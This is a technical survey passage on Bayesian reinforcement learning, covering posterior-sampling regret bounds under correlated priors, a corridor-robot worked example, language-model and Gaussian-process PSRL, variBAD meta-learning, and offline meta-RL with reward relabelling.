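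### From independent rows to any joint prior

The bounds below use S for the number of states, A for the number of actions and K for the number of episodes, and omit constants and logarithmic factors. They cover time-homogeneous MDPs, where transition probabilities and rewards are the same at every step of an episode, and time-inhomogeneous MDPs, where they may change from step to step. The agent has up to H times as much to learn in the inhomogeneous setting. The minimax rate, which is the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problems of a given size, is √(SAH²K) in the homogeneous setting and √(SAH³K) in the inhomogeneous one.

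Osband and colleagues proved a bound of S√(AH³K) for homogeneous MDPs under any prior. Their proof uses a set of plausible MDPs that very probably contains both the true MDP and the sampled one. This set allows for errors in all next-state probabilities at once, whatever the values of those states, which makes the bound too large by a factor of √(SH).

Osband and Van Roy removed the factor of √S by assuming more about the prior. In their prior, each state-action pair has its own Dirichlet belief about transitions, independent of the others, and the belief about rewards is independent too. Under a Dirichlet belief, the average value of the next state is no more uncertain than a normal variable whose spread depends on the number of observations, not on the number of states. This gives a homogeneous bound of √(SAH³K). They conjectured that the true rate was lower by another factor of √H.

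Their experiments compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that plans with the most favourable MDP that is plausible given the data. In one test, the agent moved from a starting state to one of many equally likely states, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. As the number of states grew, UCRL2's estimates became far too optimistic, even when all the transitions were known and only the rewards were uncertain. This happened because UCRL2 plans as if the errors in all the rewards were favourable at once, which is very unlikely. PSRL's estimates stayed stable. In another test, the agent earned reward on average only if it moved right at every step of a chain of up to 100 states. PSRL learned to do this at every length and in every run, although the chains were designed to be hard and were not typical draws from its prior.

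In *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023) dropped the Dirichlet assumption and studied the inhomogeneous setting. Their prior still kept rewards independent of transitions, and each step of the episode independent of the others. Their bound is λH√(SAK) + T₀. Here λ measures how much the best achievable return differs between states, and it is at most H+1. If the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps, λ is at most D+1, so the bound is much better in well-connected problems. T₀ is a start-up term that depends on the prior and can be large. They say that a joint prior over rewards and transitions "may be of interest", but that, as far as they know, all earlier work had assumed independence. The 2013 theorem did not assume independence, though its bound was looser.

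Goo and Hong (September 2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that PSRL needs none of these assumptions. For any joint prior, PSRL's regret in the inhomogeneous setting is at most of order √(SAH³K) + S²AH². A separate version of the theorem gives a leading term of √(SAH²K) in the homogeneous setting, as Osband and Van Roy had conjectured.

| Result | Setting | Assumptions about the prior | Leading term of the bound | Excess over the minimax rate |
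|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Homogeneous | None | S√(AH³K) | √(SH) |
| Osband and Van Roy | Homogeneous | Independent Dirichlet transitions, independent rewards | √(SAH³K) | √H |
| Moradipari and colleagues | Inhomogeneous | Rewards independent of transitions, steps independent of each other, some regularity conditions | λH√(SAK) | Up to √H |
| Goo and Hong | Inhomogeneous | None | √(SAH³K) | None |
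| Goo and Hong | Homogeneous | None | √(SAH²K) | None |

√(SAH³K) appears in both settings but is optimal only in the inhomogeneous one. With 100 states and 25 steps per episode, the 2013 bound is 50 times the homogeneous minimax rate, and the 2017 bound is 5 times that rate.

The new theorem is most informative over long runs. If we again ignore constants and logarithms, the term S²AH² is larger than the leading term until about episode 20,000 in a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode. Goo and Hong also assume exact sampling and planning, but a complicated joint prior can make exact sampling difficult.

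### The common empirical reference

The hard part of the proof is bounding the transition error, (Pₖ − P\*)Vₖ. If the values of the next states were fixed in advance, their average over n observed transitions would approach its expectation at a rate that did not depend on the number of states, S. But Vₖ comes from the same random draw as Pₖ. A sampled MDP that overestimates the chance that an action leads to good states may also overestimate the values of those states, and a correlated prior can strengthen this link. Bounding the error for every possible set of values at once avoids this problem, but makes the bound larger by a factor of √S.

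Goo and Hong compare both MDPs with a common reference: p̂, the observed frequencies of the next states. This splits the transition error into three parts:

- a sample part, (Pₖ − p̂)Vₖ;
- a truth part, (p̂ − P\*)V\*, where V\* is the optimal value in the true MDP;
- a mismatch part, (p̂ − P\*)(Vₖ − V\*).

The sample part and the truth part each pair an MDP's transition probabilities with its own optimal values. For any one candidate MDP, those values are fixed numbers, so a standard inequality bounds how far the observed average should be from the candidate's prediction. Goo and Hong use this bound to build a test that a candidate passes if its predictions fit the data. The true MDP passes with high probability. The test depends only on the history, so by the posterior-sampling identity the sampled MDP is just as likely to pass. This argument does not require any components of the prior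 to be independent of each other.

The mismatch part still has a factor of √S, because both p̂ and Vₖ depend on the data, but Vₖ approaches V\* as the agent learns. Goo and Hong use the Bellman equation to show that the variance of Vₖ − V\* over an episode is at most 2H times the sum of that episode's reward errors, transition errors and regret. The factor of √S therefore multiplies a quantity that is small when the agent is doing well, and it affects only the S²AH² term. Bounding the variances of Vₖ and V\* separately would have left a term of order H² in every episode and kept √S in the leading term.

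Goo and Hong also explain why the approach used by Moradipari and colleagues does not extend directly to all priors. It multiplies the amount the agent has to learn by a measure of how much regret the agent incurs to gain information. In one example, an agent arrives at random in one of A states, each with A actions, only one of which leads to a reward. If the same action is best in every state under the prior, the agent has little to learn, but each failure rules out only one action. If each state has its own best action, which is one of two candidates, the agent has much more to learn, but a single try reveals the best action in that state. The product is of order A under both priors, but multiplying the larger value of each factor gives A²/log A, which is too large for either prior.

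### Slips as evidence about the goal

As an example of a correlated prior, suppose the robot in the corridor has to find a leaking pipe. Water from a leak in room A tends to run into the corridor, while water from room B usually drains away, so the designer expects the floor to be slippery more often when the goal is in room A. The prior makes slippery and dry floors equally likely, and puts the goal in room A with probability 0.8 if the floor is slippery and 0.2 if it is dry. The robot slips with probability 0.8 on a slippery floor and 0.2 on a dry one. It tests its wheels once before its first run and slips.

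| Floor | Goal | Prior probability | Probability of a slip | Probability after one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | A | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Slippery | B | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Dry | A | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Dry | B | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The slip has raised the probability that the goal is in room A from 0.50 to 0.68, though the robot has not seen any reward. If the wheels had gripped, the probability would have fallen to 0.32. On a known floor, the chance of a slip does not depend on the goal. But the robot does not know which kind of floor it is on, and averaged over both kinds, a slip has probability 0.68 if the goal is in room A and 0.32 if it is in room B.

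More slips would raise the probability further, but never above 0.8, the value the designer chose for slippery floors. By observing the floor, the robot can learn which of the designer's assumptions about the goal applies, but not whether those assumptions are correct.

A PSRL robot must now draw the floor and the goal together. After the slip, it should draw a slippery floor with the goal in room A 64% of the time. If it drew the two separately, with probabilities 0.80 and 0.68, it would get this pair only 54% of the time, and the posterior-sampling identity would no longer hold. PSRL also doesn't use slips to update its belief until the run ends, whereas variBAD, a meta-learning method that updates its belief at every step, could use them immediately.

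If the assumed correlation is right, PSRL walks to the correct room first after the test slip with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or about 0.56, compared with 0.50 under an independent prior. A robot that always chose the likelier room would succeed 68% of the time. If floors and goals are unrelated, the false correlation does no harm here, because either room is right half the time. If the designer has the relationship backwards, PSRL's success rate falls to about 0.44.

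In this corridor the mistake lasts for one run, since the first room the robot enters reveals where the goal is. The mistake lasts longer if the reward sensor is less reliable. Suppose the goal is in room B, but repeated slips have raised the probability of room A to almost 0.8. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, a reading of 0 in room A lowers that probability to about 0.31. If the two rooms had started out equally likely, the same reading would have lowered it to 0.10. If the robot never receives evidence about reward, the mistake persists.

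A prior that rules out the truth is worse. Suppose the designer was certain that the goal was in room A if the floor was slippery and in room B if it was dry, but in fact the floor was slippery and the goal was in room B. A single reliable reward of 0 in room A would convince the robot that the floor was dry, however often it had slipped. Goo and Hong's theorem covers any prior, but it averages over MDPs drawn from that prior, so it does not bound the regret of an agent whose prior is wrong.

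A designer therefore needs a reason for a correlated prior, such as a known mechanism or records from many similar buildings. The robot cannot learn the relationship from one building, which provides only one pairing of floor and goal. An independent prior is also an assumption, and if leaks do make the floor slippery, a robot with independent beliefs ignores useful evidence each time it slips.

### Gaussian-process PSRL: sampling only the dynamics

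Robots and other physical systems often have continuous states, such as positions and speeds, so an agent cannot keep a separate count for each one. In an analysis published in March 2026, Flynn and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, usually one that makes similar inputs likely to have similar outputs. In their model, the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one such function from its posterior and plans with it.

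The reward function is known, so the agent samples only the dynamics, and all the regret comes from errors about transitions. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of dimensions, the Bayesian regret over T steps is at most of order H√(γT), where γ is the information the agent expects to gain about the dynamics. Smoother dynamics have a smaller γ, since each observation reveals more about nearby states.

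The proof has to account for noise, which could in principle push the state arbitrarily far, into regions where the agent has learned nothing. Flynn and colleagues show that, with high probability, every state the agent visits lies within a distance that grows only like √(log T). Earlier proofs either assumed a bounded state space or gave weaker bounds. In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task with 20 steps per episode, regret grew at close to the predicted rates over 100 episodes and was lower under smoother priors.

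Gaussian processes can also represent links between rewards and dynamics. Flynn and colleagues describe 2025 work by Bayrooti and others that draws both from one joint process, so observations of the dynamics can improve the agent's estimate of the reward. Its regret bound applies only to systems with deterministic dynamics.

### Language-model PSRL: a belief written as text

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, applied PSRL to tasks described in ordinary language. The agent's belief is a written summary of what it knows about the transitions and rewards and how sure it is. The agent uses three language models, none of which is instructed to explore. The first reads the summary and writes a plausible hypothesis about the environment. The second chooses actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true. After the episode, the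 third revises the summary based on what happened.

A text summary is only an approximate posterior, as Arumugam and Griffiths acknowledge, so the regret bounds do not carry over. The sampled hypotheses also have to vary enough for the agent to explore. In a test with five options, one of which succeeded 60% of the time and the others 40%, the agent often repeated the option with the most successes so far. Raising the sampling model's temperature, which makes its output more random, fixed this. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent had lower regret over 100 choices than ordinary posterior sampling.

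RiverSwim requires beliefs about both transitions and rewards. The agent can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim upstream, where each attempt succeeds only 35% of the time, for a reward of 1. In a version with three states, the agent failed with GPT-4o, which could not keep the long written belief up to date. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, it did about as well as ordinary PSRL. Planning problems returned when Arumugam and Griffiths made the river longer. Both models date from 2024, so current models may not fail in the same ways.

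Arumugam and Griffiths also tested a prior that could exclude the right answer. An agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's technical problem by asking questions and suggesting fixes. GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities, and the list sometimes left out the real cause. PSRL cannot recover from such an omission, though no competing agent did significantly better. When they made sure that the real solution was on the list, without marking it as correct, PSRL did far better than the others.

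In the word game Wordle, the agent has six attempts to find a hidden five-letter word and learns after each letter whether it is in the word and in the right place. Only the complete word earns a reward. The hidden word determines both the reward and the feedback, which is part of the next state, so the agent keeps a single belief about the word. This is an extreme case of a correlated prior because the feedback on each letter changes the agent's belief about the reward long before it receives one. PSRL running on GPT-4o had lower regret than the competing agents on the same model. The best competitor was not significantly better than PSRL on GPT-4o even when it ran on the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

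## variBAD: one task variable for rewards and transitions

Bayes-adaptive planning and posterior sampling both start from a prior and a rule for updating it. For a simulated robot with many joints, it is hard to list the unknown transition and reward parameters, let alone choose a prior over them. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) present variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning, a method that learns the prior and the update rule from practice on many related tasks. The agent keeps a single belief about a learned task variable, m, which represents the rewards and transitions together. Its conclusions about reward therefore depend on which tasks it practised on.

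### Practice as a source of the prior

Meta-training means training an agent on many related tasks so that it can infer and solve a new one quickly. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes this as learning on two levels, in which the agent acquires knowledge common to all the tasks and uses it to adapt to each one from little data. Meta-testing then measures how well the agent adapts to tasks it has not trained on.

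In variBAD, the designer supplies a distribution over MDPs that share the same states and actions. Each training task is drawn from this distribution and has its own reward and transition functions. At test time, the agent faces a new task from the same distribution and is scored on the reward it collects while still working out which task it is in. During this stage, the agent updates only its belief, and the network weights stay fixed.

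The distribution of training tasks thus serves as the prior. If the designer draws reward functions and transition functions independently, the agent practises under an independent prior. If certain rewards tend to come with certain dynamics, the prior is correlated, as it was for the leaking pipe. In meta-training, however, such a correlation can arise unintentionally.

### From experience to a belief

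For training task i, variBAD replaces the task's own reward and transition functions with shared ones that take m as an extra input:

Rᵢ(r|s,a,s′) ≈ R(r|s,a,s′,mᵢ)

Tᵢ(s′|s,a) ≈ T(s′|s,a,mᵢ)

The shared functions R and T are neural networks that the agent learns from all the tasks at once. The vector m must contain everything that distinguishes one task from another. In the 2019 experiments m has five numbers, which are much easier to infer than the weights of a network.

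Three components work together:

- The encoder is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. After each step it reads the latest action, reward and state, and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in m. These define a Gaussian distribution, q(m|hₜ), the agent's approximate posterior given its history hₜ.
- The two decoders are the networks R and T. Given a value of m, one predicts rewards and the other predicts next states.
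- The policy chooses the action. Its inputs are the current state and the means and variances from the encoder.

The encoder performs amortised inference, which means that training takes a lot of computation but each later belief update takes only one pass through the network. The agent does not use the decoders at test time, and it does no planning because the policy has already learned how to act on each kind of belief.

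variBAD differs from posterior sampling in giving the policy the whole posterior instead of a sample from it. In the 100-room example, PSRL never pressed the button that lit a lamp over the goal. A policy that receives the posterior's variances can learn to press the button when they are high and ignore it when they are low. Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of episodes in the same task, so it can also learn to account for the time left.

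### One bound, two prediction terms

The encoder and decoders learn by predicting. Ideally, training would maximise the log-probability that the model assigns to the observed states and rewards, which statisticians call the evidence. Computing it would require an average over every possible m. For any distribution q, however, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound that is easier to estimate:

log p(trajectory) ≥ E_q[log p(trajectory|m)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

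KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior and is zero when the two are equal. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since the trajectory consists of transitions and rewards, its log-probability splits into two sums. At step t, variBAD's version of the bound is

ELBOₜ = E_q[Σ log T(sᵢ₊₁|sᵢ,aᵢ,m) + Σ log R(rᵢ₊₁|sᵢ,aᵢ,sᵢ₊₁,m)] − KL(q(m|hₜ) ‖ q(m|hₜ₋₁))

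with the initial state counted as a transition. The first sum scores the predicted transitions and the second the predicted rewards. Both run over the whole trajectory, including steps that come after t. The encoder has read only the past, but during training the future is on record, so the decoders can practise predicting it. In this way the encoder learns what past experience implies about states that the agent has not visited yet.

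The last term uses the previous posterior as the prior for the current one. In a longer journal version, also called *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021) liken this to Bayesian filtering, in which each belief becomes the prior for the next observation. They report that it works better in practice than a fixed prior. The comparison is loose, because exact filtering would combine the previous belief with the likelihood of the newest step alone, while this objective evaluates the likelihood of the entire trajectory again at every t. VariBAD's posterior is also not guaranteed to be close to the true one.

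In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) get closer to such a guarantee by using extra information. The designer of the training tasks usually knows where each goal is, so the researchers train a belief network to predict the true task description from the agent's experience. Given that experience, the description is an exact sample from the posterior, so a flexible enough network trained on enough samples will approach the posterior. VariBAD doesn't need these labels, but it has to learn which differences between tasks matter without them.

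The policy learns separately, by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its loss could also train the encoder, but Zintgraf and colleagues found this unnecessary and did not backpropagate it into the encoder, which made training much faster. The encoder therefore learns to form beliefs from the prediction objective alone, although its training data still depends on the policy.

### Where the separation is lost

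The two sums in the ELBO look like the two groups that made the corridor robot's posterior factorise, but here both contain the same unknown, m. Humplik and colleagues write out the exact posterior for a task variable w of this kind:

p(w|history) ∝ p(w) × p(s₀|w) × ∏ P(s′|s,a,w) × ∏ R(r|s,a,s′,w)

The agent updates the same belief after every transition and every reward. If rewards and transitions were correlated across the training tasks, observing a transition can change the rewards the agent predicts.

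Suppose a designer wants the corridor robot to handle dry and slippery floors with the goal in either room, but trains it on only three of the four combinations: a dry floor with the goal in A, a dry floor with the goal in B, and a slippery floor with the goal in A. Each makes up a third of the training tasks. As before, the robot slips with probability 0.8 on a slippery floor and 0.2 on a dry one.

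| Evidence so far | Dry, goal in A | Dry, goal in B | Slippery, goal in A | Total probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One slip | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Two slips | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

These are the correct posteriors for the three training tasks, and variBAD's objective favours an encoder that reproduces them, because using slips as evidence makes its reward predictions more accurate during training. But in a building with a slippery floor and the goal in B, each slip makes the robot more confident about the wrong room, even though the designer never meant slips to be evidence about the goal.

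Removing the transition decoder would not solve this, because the encoder would still read the states, and the reward term alone would still train it to treat slips as evidence. The form of the Gaussian does not separate rewards from transitions either. The five numbers in m are independent of each other under q, but nothing assigns some of them to rewards and the rest to transitions, so a single number can influence both decoders.

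If the training tasks covered all four combinations equally, slips would not improve the reward predictions, and an ideal encoder would keep evidence about rewards separate from evidence about transitions. VariBAD can therefore learn a factorised belief, but only from the data. With few training tasks, accidental pairings of rewards and transitions are hard to avoid.

### The hidden goal on a 5×5 grid

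Zintgraf and colleagues first tested variBAD on a problem small enough to program the Bayes-optimal policy by hand. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 5×5 grid and cannot see the goal, which is in a random cell that is never right next to the start. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and its moves always succeed. Each step that ends on the goal gives a reward of +1, and every other step gives −0.1. After 15 steps the agent returns to the start, but the goal does not move. Training covered four such episodes, or 60 steps.

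The transitions are known and the same in every task, so only the reward is uncertain. A reward of −0.1 rules out the agent's current cell as the goal, and a reward of +1 confirms it. Finding the goal early is valuable because the agent can stay there and keep collecting +1. If the goal is in the opposite corner, eight moves away, an agent that knows its location receives seven penalties and then eight rewards, for a return of 7.3. An agent that searches for all 15 steps without finding the goal gets −1.5.

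The Bayes-optimal policy sweeps through the cells that could still hold the goal. From the second episode on, its average return equals that of a policy that knows where the goal is. VariBAD reaches the same return by the third episode. Posterior sampling needs six episodes, because the shortest route to each sampled goal crosses many cells already ruled out.

VariBAD's results are averages over 20 training runs. In four of them, it learned exactly the Bayes-optimal strategy. In the others it came very close, but the cells it still had to search in the second episode did not all lie on one shortest path from the start. RL², an older method with a recurrent network but no decoders, also came close to the optimum but did not match it exactly in any run. Its performance dropped after the fourth episode, the last one covered in its training, while variBAD's remained stable through the sixth.

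The reward decoder's predictions show what the agent believes about the task. In plots by Zintgraf and colleagues, the predicted probability of reward fell to about zero in cells the agent had visited, while unvisited cells remained plausible until it found the goal. The variances of m then dropped almost to zero. According to the 2021 version, the predicted probabilities were generally a little too high.

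That version adds a second search problem, in which the goal lies somewhere on a semicircle of radius 1 and the agent receives a reward only within 0.2 of it. VariBAD learned to walk along the arc until it found the goal. PEARL, the comparison method, also infers a task variable but acts on one sample of it at a time, much as posterior sampling does. It headed for a single guessed position in each episode and needed many more episodes to find the goal.

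### Simulated robots

The larger tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. An "ant" has four legs, and a "half-cheetah" and a "walker" each have two.

| Test | What differs between tasks | Part of the MDP that varies |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid | Position of the goal | Reward |
| AntDir, HalfCheetahDir | Running forwards or backwards | Reward |
| HalfCheetahVel | Target speed | Reward |
| Walker | Physical parameters of the system | Transitions |

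In these tests, variBAD adapted within the first episode of 200 steps and came close to the performance of a policy that was given the true task. RL² also adapted within one episode, but it did worse than variBAD on HalfCheetahDir and was less stable in training. PEARL began to do well only in the third episode. HalfCheetahDir has only two possible tasks, yet PEARL could spend either of its first two episodes running the wrong way because it kept using the same sample regardless of the rewards it received.

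However, PEARL needed far less experience during meta-training because it can reuse old data. By the rough estimates in the 2019 paper, training on HalfCheetahDir took 24 hours with PEARL, 48 with variBAD and 60 with RL². The 2021 version also reports that variBAD was the first method to completely solve two of the three tasks in Meta-World ML1, a set of robot-arm problems.

None of the tests in the table varies rewards and transitions together, so they can't show whether variBAD confuses the two. The general method includes a transition term, but according to the appendix, Zintgraf and colleagues trained only the reward decoder in all the MuJoCo experiments. They did this even for Walker, where the dynamics vary, because it gave better results. The Walker agent's belief about its own body therefore came from learning to predict rewards.

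### Evidence about reward that is not a reward

The original MuJoCo tasks provide informative rewards at almost every step. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tests variBAD on a version of HalfCheetahDir in which the agent receives the reward for running in the right direction only once it is more than five units from the start. The best strategy is to run far enough one way to find out whether it is right, and turn around if it isn't. VariBAD's average return on this task was −1.1.

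An agent that received the exact Bayesian belief as an input, 50:50 until the first informative reward and certain afterwards, scored −3.0, so poor inference was not the main cause. Neither agent had discovered in training that running far from the start could bring a higher reward. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore added two bonuses during meta-training, one for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief and the other for visiting places where the decoders predict badly. The resulting method, HyperX, scored 819.6 with both bonuses, 462 with only the first and −0.7 with only the second.

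Their Treasure Mountain problem gives the agent a different kind of evidence. A treasure lies somewhere on a circle around a mountain. The agent can walk round the circle until it finds the treasure, or accept a penalty for climbing the mountain, where its observation includes the treasure's coordinates. Climbing first gives the higher expected return. VariBAD always learned to walk round the circle, while HyperX learned to climb in all ten training runs.

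The view from the top of the mountain reveals where the reward is, as the letter feedback did in Wordle, though neither is itself a reward. An agent that updated its belief about reward only from rewards would have no reason to climb the mountain. A single task variable can represent such evidence without a special mechanism, which is the main argument for sharing one belief between rewards and transitions.

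### Separate variables for goals and dynamics

Other methods separate beliefs about rewards and transitions by design. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) compares a model with one shared latent variable to a structured model with two. In the structured model, z_d is used only to predict transitions and z_r only to predict rewards, and each has its own prior. The corridor derivation then applies again, so the posterior factorises.

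In the example with three training buildings, separate beliefs would put the goal in A with probability 2/3 however often the robot slipped. They would also give the missing combination, a slippery floor with the goal in B, a prior probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, whereas the shared belief gave it zero. Perez and colleagues make the same point with three factors of ten values each, which produce 1,000 combinations. A single variable needs data from a sizeable share of those combinations, while separate variables might need data on only the 30 individual values.

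The main experiment used a simulated ant that had to find out which one of its four legs was disabled and which way to run. The models trained on 12 of the 28 combinations of leg and direction.

- On five new combinations of familiar legs and directions, the shared and structured models did equally well.
- On a direction that had never appeared in training, the structured model did best.

The first result fits poorly with the counting argument, which implies an advantage on new combinations. Perez and colleagues suggest that this advantage would appear with more factors. Both models beat PEARL on both tests, even though PEARL had up to about 15 times as much training data.

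Petangoda, Pascual-Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Skill Embeddings for Reinforcement Learning*, did find a benefit on new combinations. Their policy receives one vector for the dynamics and another for the goal. In a task where a cart balances a pole, with three possible weights and three target positions, separate vectors matched a single vector on the training tasks and started with better performance on combinations left out of training. On a robot arm with three possible shapes and three goals, the average starting score on new combinations was −21.96 ± 2.20 with separate vectors and −24.29 ± 1.50 with a single one. These ranges overlap, so the arm result is only weak evidence of a benefit.

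To separate rewards from transitions, Perez and colleagues have to specify in advance which factors vary and whether each affects rewards or transitions. Petangoda and colleagues need to know during training which tasks share the same dynamics and which share the same goal. This information is easy to get in a simulator but harder to get from records of real machines. Using separate variables also discards any real link between rewards and transitions, such as a leak that makes the floor slippery.

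Neither method is a version of variBAD with two posteriors. Perez and colleagues sample latent variables from the current belief and plan with them, ignoring what the agent will learn as it acts. Petangoda and colleagues learn a distribution for each labelled task and refit it for each new task. The linear models of You and Kurniawati, which have exact and separate posteriors for rewards and transitions, are closer to a Bayesian agent with two beliefs.

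Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021) use "disentangled" in a different sense. In *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, one variable represents the task and another represents the parts of the current state that the agent can't observe. The task variable still covers rewards and transitions together.

### Beyond the training tasks

Zintgraf and colleagues warn that when a new task falls outside the training distribution, the inference is likely to be wrong, because the encoder learned both its prior and its update rule from other tasks. The policy may also receive a belief unlike any in training, which it has not learned to act on. They suggest that large errors in the decoders' predictions could serve as a warning, and that the encoder, decoders and policy might all need further training.

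Training on more tasks does not necessarily help. When Perez and colleagues tested PEARL on the unseen running direction, a version trained on 40 tasks did slightly worse than one trained on far fewer.

Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like variBAD struggle when rewards are rare because they learn by reconstructing rewards. Their method, SimBelief, adds a second belief that records how similar tasks are. It defines the distance between two tasks as the sum of their differences in predicted rewards, predicted transitions, and the action the model infers from two successive states. The policy receives a mixture of this belief and a variBAD-style one. Zhang and Qian report that SimBelief outperforms earlier methods on simulated robots with sparse rewards and adapts better to tasks outside the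 training range. But because the distance is a sum, two tasks with different goals can be as far apart as two tasks with different dynamics, so SimBelief does not restore the separation between rewards and transitions either.

*VariBASed* (2026) returns to planning by combining a learned belief like variBAD's with a search at decision time. The search uses sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. This shifts computation from training to acting. The method improved performance in small experiments but has yet to be tested on longer and more varied tasks.

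Hoppmann and Scholz instead trace the development of agents from early recurrent ones such as RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large general-purpose system. They observe that large models increasingly adapt in ways that used to require purpose-built training, and that it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning. In a recurrent agent without variBAD's decoders, the belief about reward is implicit in the network's memory, so a researcher cannot directly read how a slip has changed the rewards the agent expects.

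## Offline meta-learning when rewards are ambiguous or missing

VariBAD trains by choosing its own actions in the training tasks. Where this is expensive, as in robotics or healthcare, researchers instead train agents on logs of earlier behaviour. In offline meta-learning, the agent learns its prior and update rule from logs of other agents acting in the training tasks, and must then adapt to a new task. Its beliefs about reward can go wrong if each task's logs cover only the places where that task gives rewards, or if the agent can gather more experience but only without reward labels.

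### What two expert logs leave out

Suppose a designer trains one robot in a building with the goal in room A, and another in a building with the goal in room B. After training, the first always walks left, the second always walks right, and each receives a reward of 1. The designer then uses the logs of these trips to train a variBAD-style encoder to infer where the goal is.

The logs are equally consistent with two buildings that have one goal each and with a single building that has a goal in both rooms. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem MDP ambiguity. A decoder that predicts a reward of 1 in either room makes no errors on the logs, so it needs no task variable. If the encoder does learn to tell the tasks apart, it can do so from the first step, because in the logs a step to the left always means that the goal is in room A.

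That inference is valid for the logs, because the robots that made them had already learned where their goals were, but it is invalid for a new robot, which takes its first step without knowing where the goal is. The encoder treats the new robot's actions as if an informed expert had chosen them, which is the mistake in the example of the prize and the frog. When the new robot steps left, it becomes certain that the goal is in room A, but it may find nothing there. The encoder was never trained on a reward of 0 in room A, so it has not learned how to interpret one.

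Formally, logs are ambiguous if a single MDP, combined with two different policies, could have produced the data from two of the training tasks. More data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the logs are identifiable, meaning free of this ambiguity, if the logs of every two tasks share a state-action pair for which the tasks differ in reward or transitions.

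Many standard tests meet this condition. In HalfCheetahVel, the reward always depends on how far the robot's speed is from the target, so almost any step helps to identify the task. In Walker, the robot's physical parameters affect nearly every transition. The condition is hard to meet when rewards are sparse and each log covers only its own goal. Transitions can be ambiguous too, for instance if the tasks differ only in the location of a circular room's exit and each expert walks straight to the exit in its own task.

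A complete training log usually includes some early mistakes, and a single trip to the wrong room would satisfy the theorem's condition in principle. But the theorem assumes unlimited data, and with finite data a few mistakes may not be enough. On the semicircle task, where the logged trajectories mostly reached their goals, the learned belief placed the reward at the first point the agent visited on the arc.

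### Reward relabelling

Dorfman and colleagues propose policy replaying as a general remedy. For each training task, the designer repeatedly picks a trained policy at random, runs it in that task, and records what happens. The robot trained for room B then also visits room B in the building where the goal is in A, and receives a reward of 0. This guarantees identifiable data as long as the original policies visited informative states, but it requires collecting new data.

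If the tasks differ only in reward, the designer can get the same effect from existing logs. The same actions would have taken the robot along the same path into room B wherever the goal was, so the designer can keep the path and recompute its rewards under the other task's reward function. Dorfman and colleagues call this reward relabelling. In their experiments, they joined several episodes into one training record, then replaced the first or second half with episodes from another task, relabelled to match the remaining half.

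With two episodes per record, the encoder should learn the following probabilities from the first episode:

| Evidence in the first episode | Probability of A, original logs | Probability of A, relabelled logs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot steps left, no reward yet | 1 | 1/2 |
| Robot enters A, reward 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot enters A, reward 0 | Never occurs | 0 |

Relabelling supplies the missing case and stops the first step from revealing the goal. With more than two goals, however, replacing half of each record only partly solves the second problem. If there were 80 goals and every logged robot walked straight to its own, the robot in the first episode would still head for the correct goal half the time. The encoder would then probably assign probability 1/2 to whichever goal the robot approaches, although the correct probability is 1/80 for a robot that doesn't know its goal. Drawing every episode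 from a randomly chosen policy would remove this bias.

Relabelling requires the designer to know the reward functions of the training tasks, because the log of a trip into room B contains only the reward the robot received there in that building. Dorfman and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a designer usually specifies a task through its reward. Relabelling also requires the transitions to be the same across tasks. A trip recorded on a dry floor does not show how the robot would have moved on a slippery one, so recomputing the rewards cannot turn it into a record from a building with slippery floors.

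An earlier version of the work, Dorfman and Tamar's *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), allowed transitions to vary and assumed instead that the prior over rewards and transitions was factorised. Relabelling then combines one task's transitions with another's rewards, and the factorised prior guarantees that this combination is possible. Dorfman and Tamar argued that a wrong assumption would only add possibilities for the agent to rule out. With the leaking pipe, however, it would also teach the encoder to ignore slips that are evidence about the goal.

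### How much relabelling helps

BOReL, the complete method, trains a variBAD-style encoder on relabelled or replayed data, attaches the resulting belief to every state in the log, and trains a policy on these hyper-states. Dorfman and colleagues tested it on seven problems, measuring the average reward in the first few episodes of unseen tasks. Without relabelling or replaying, it did poorly on the four problems where informative states did not overlap: the 5×5 grid, the semicircle, a simulated ant on the semicircle, and the room with a hidden exit. On the other three, relabelling or replaying made little difference. They published the comparison as graphs, without a table of scores.

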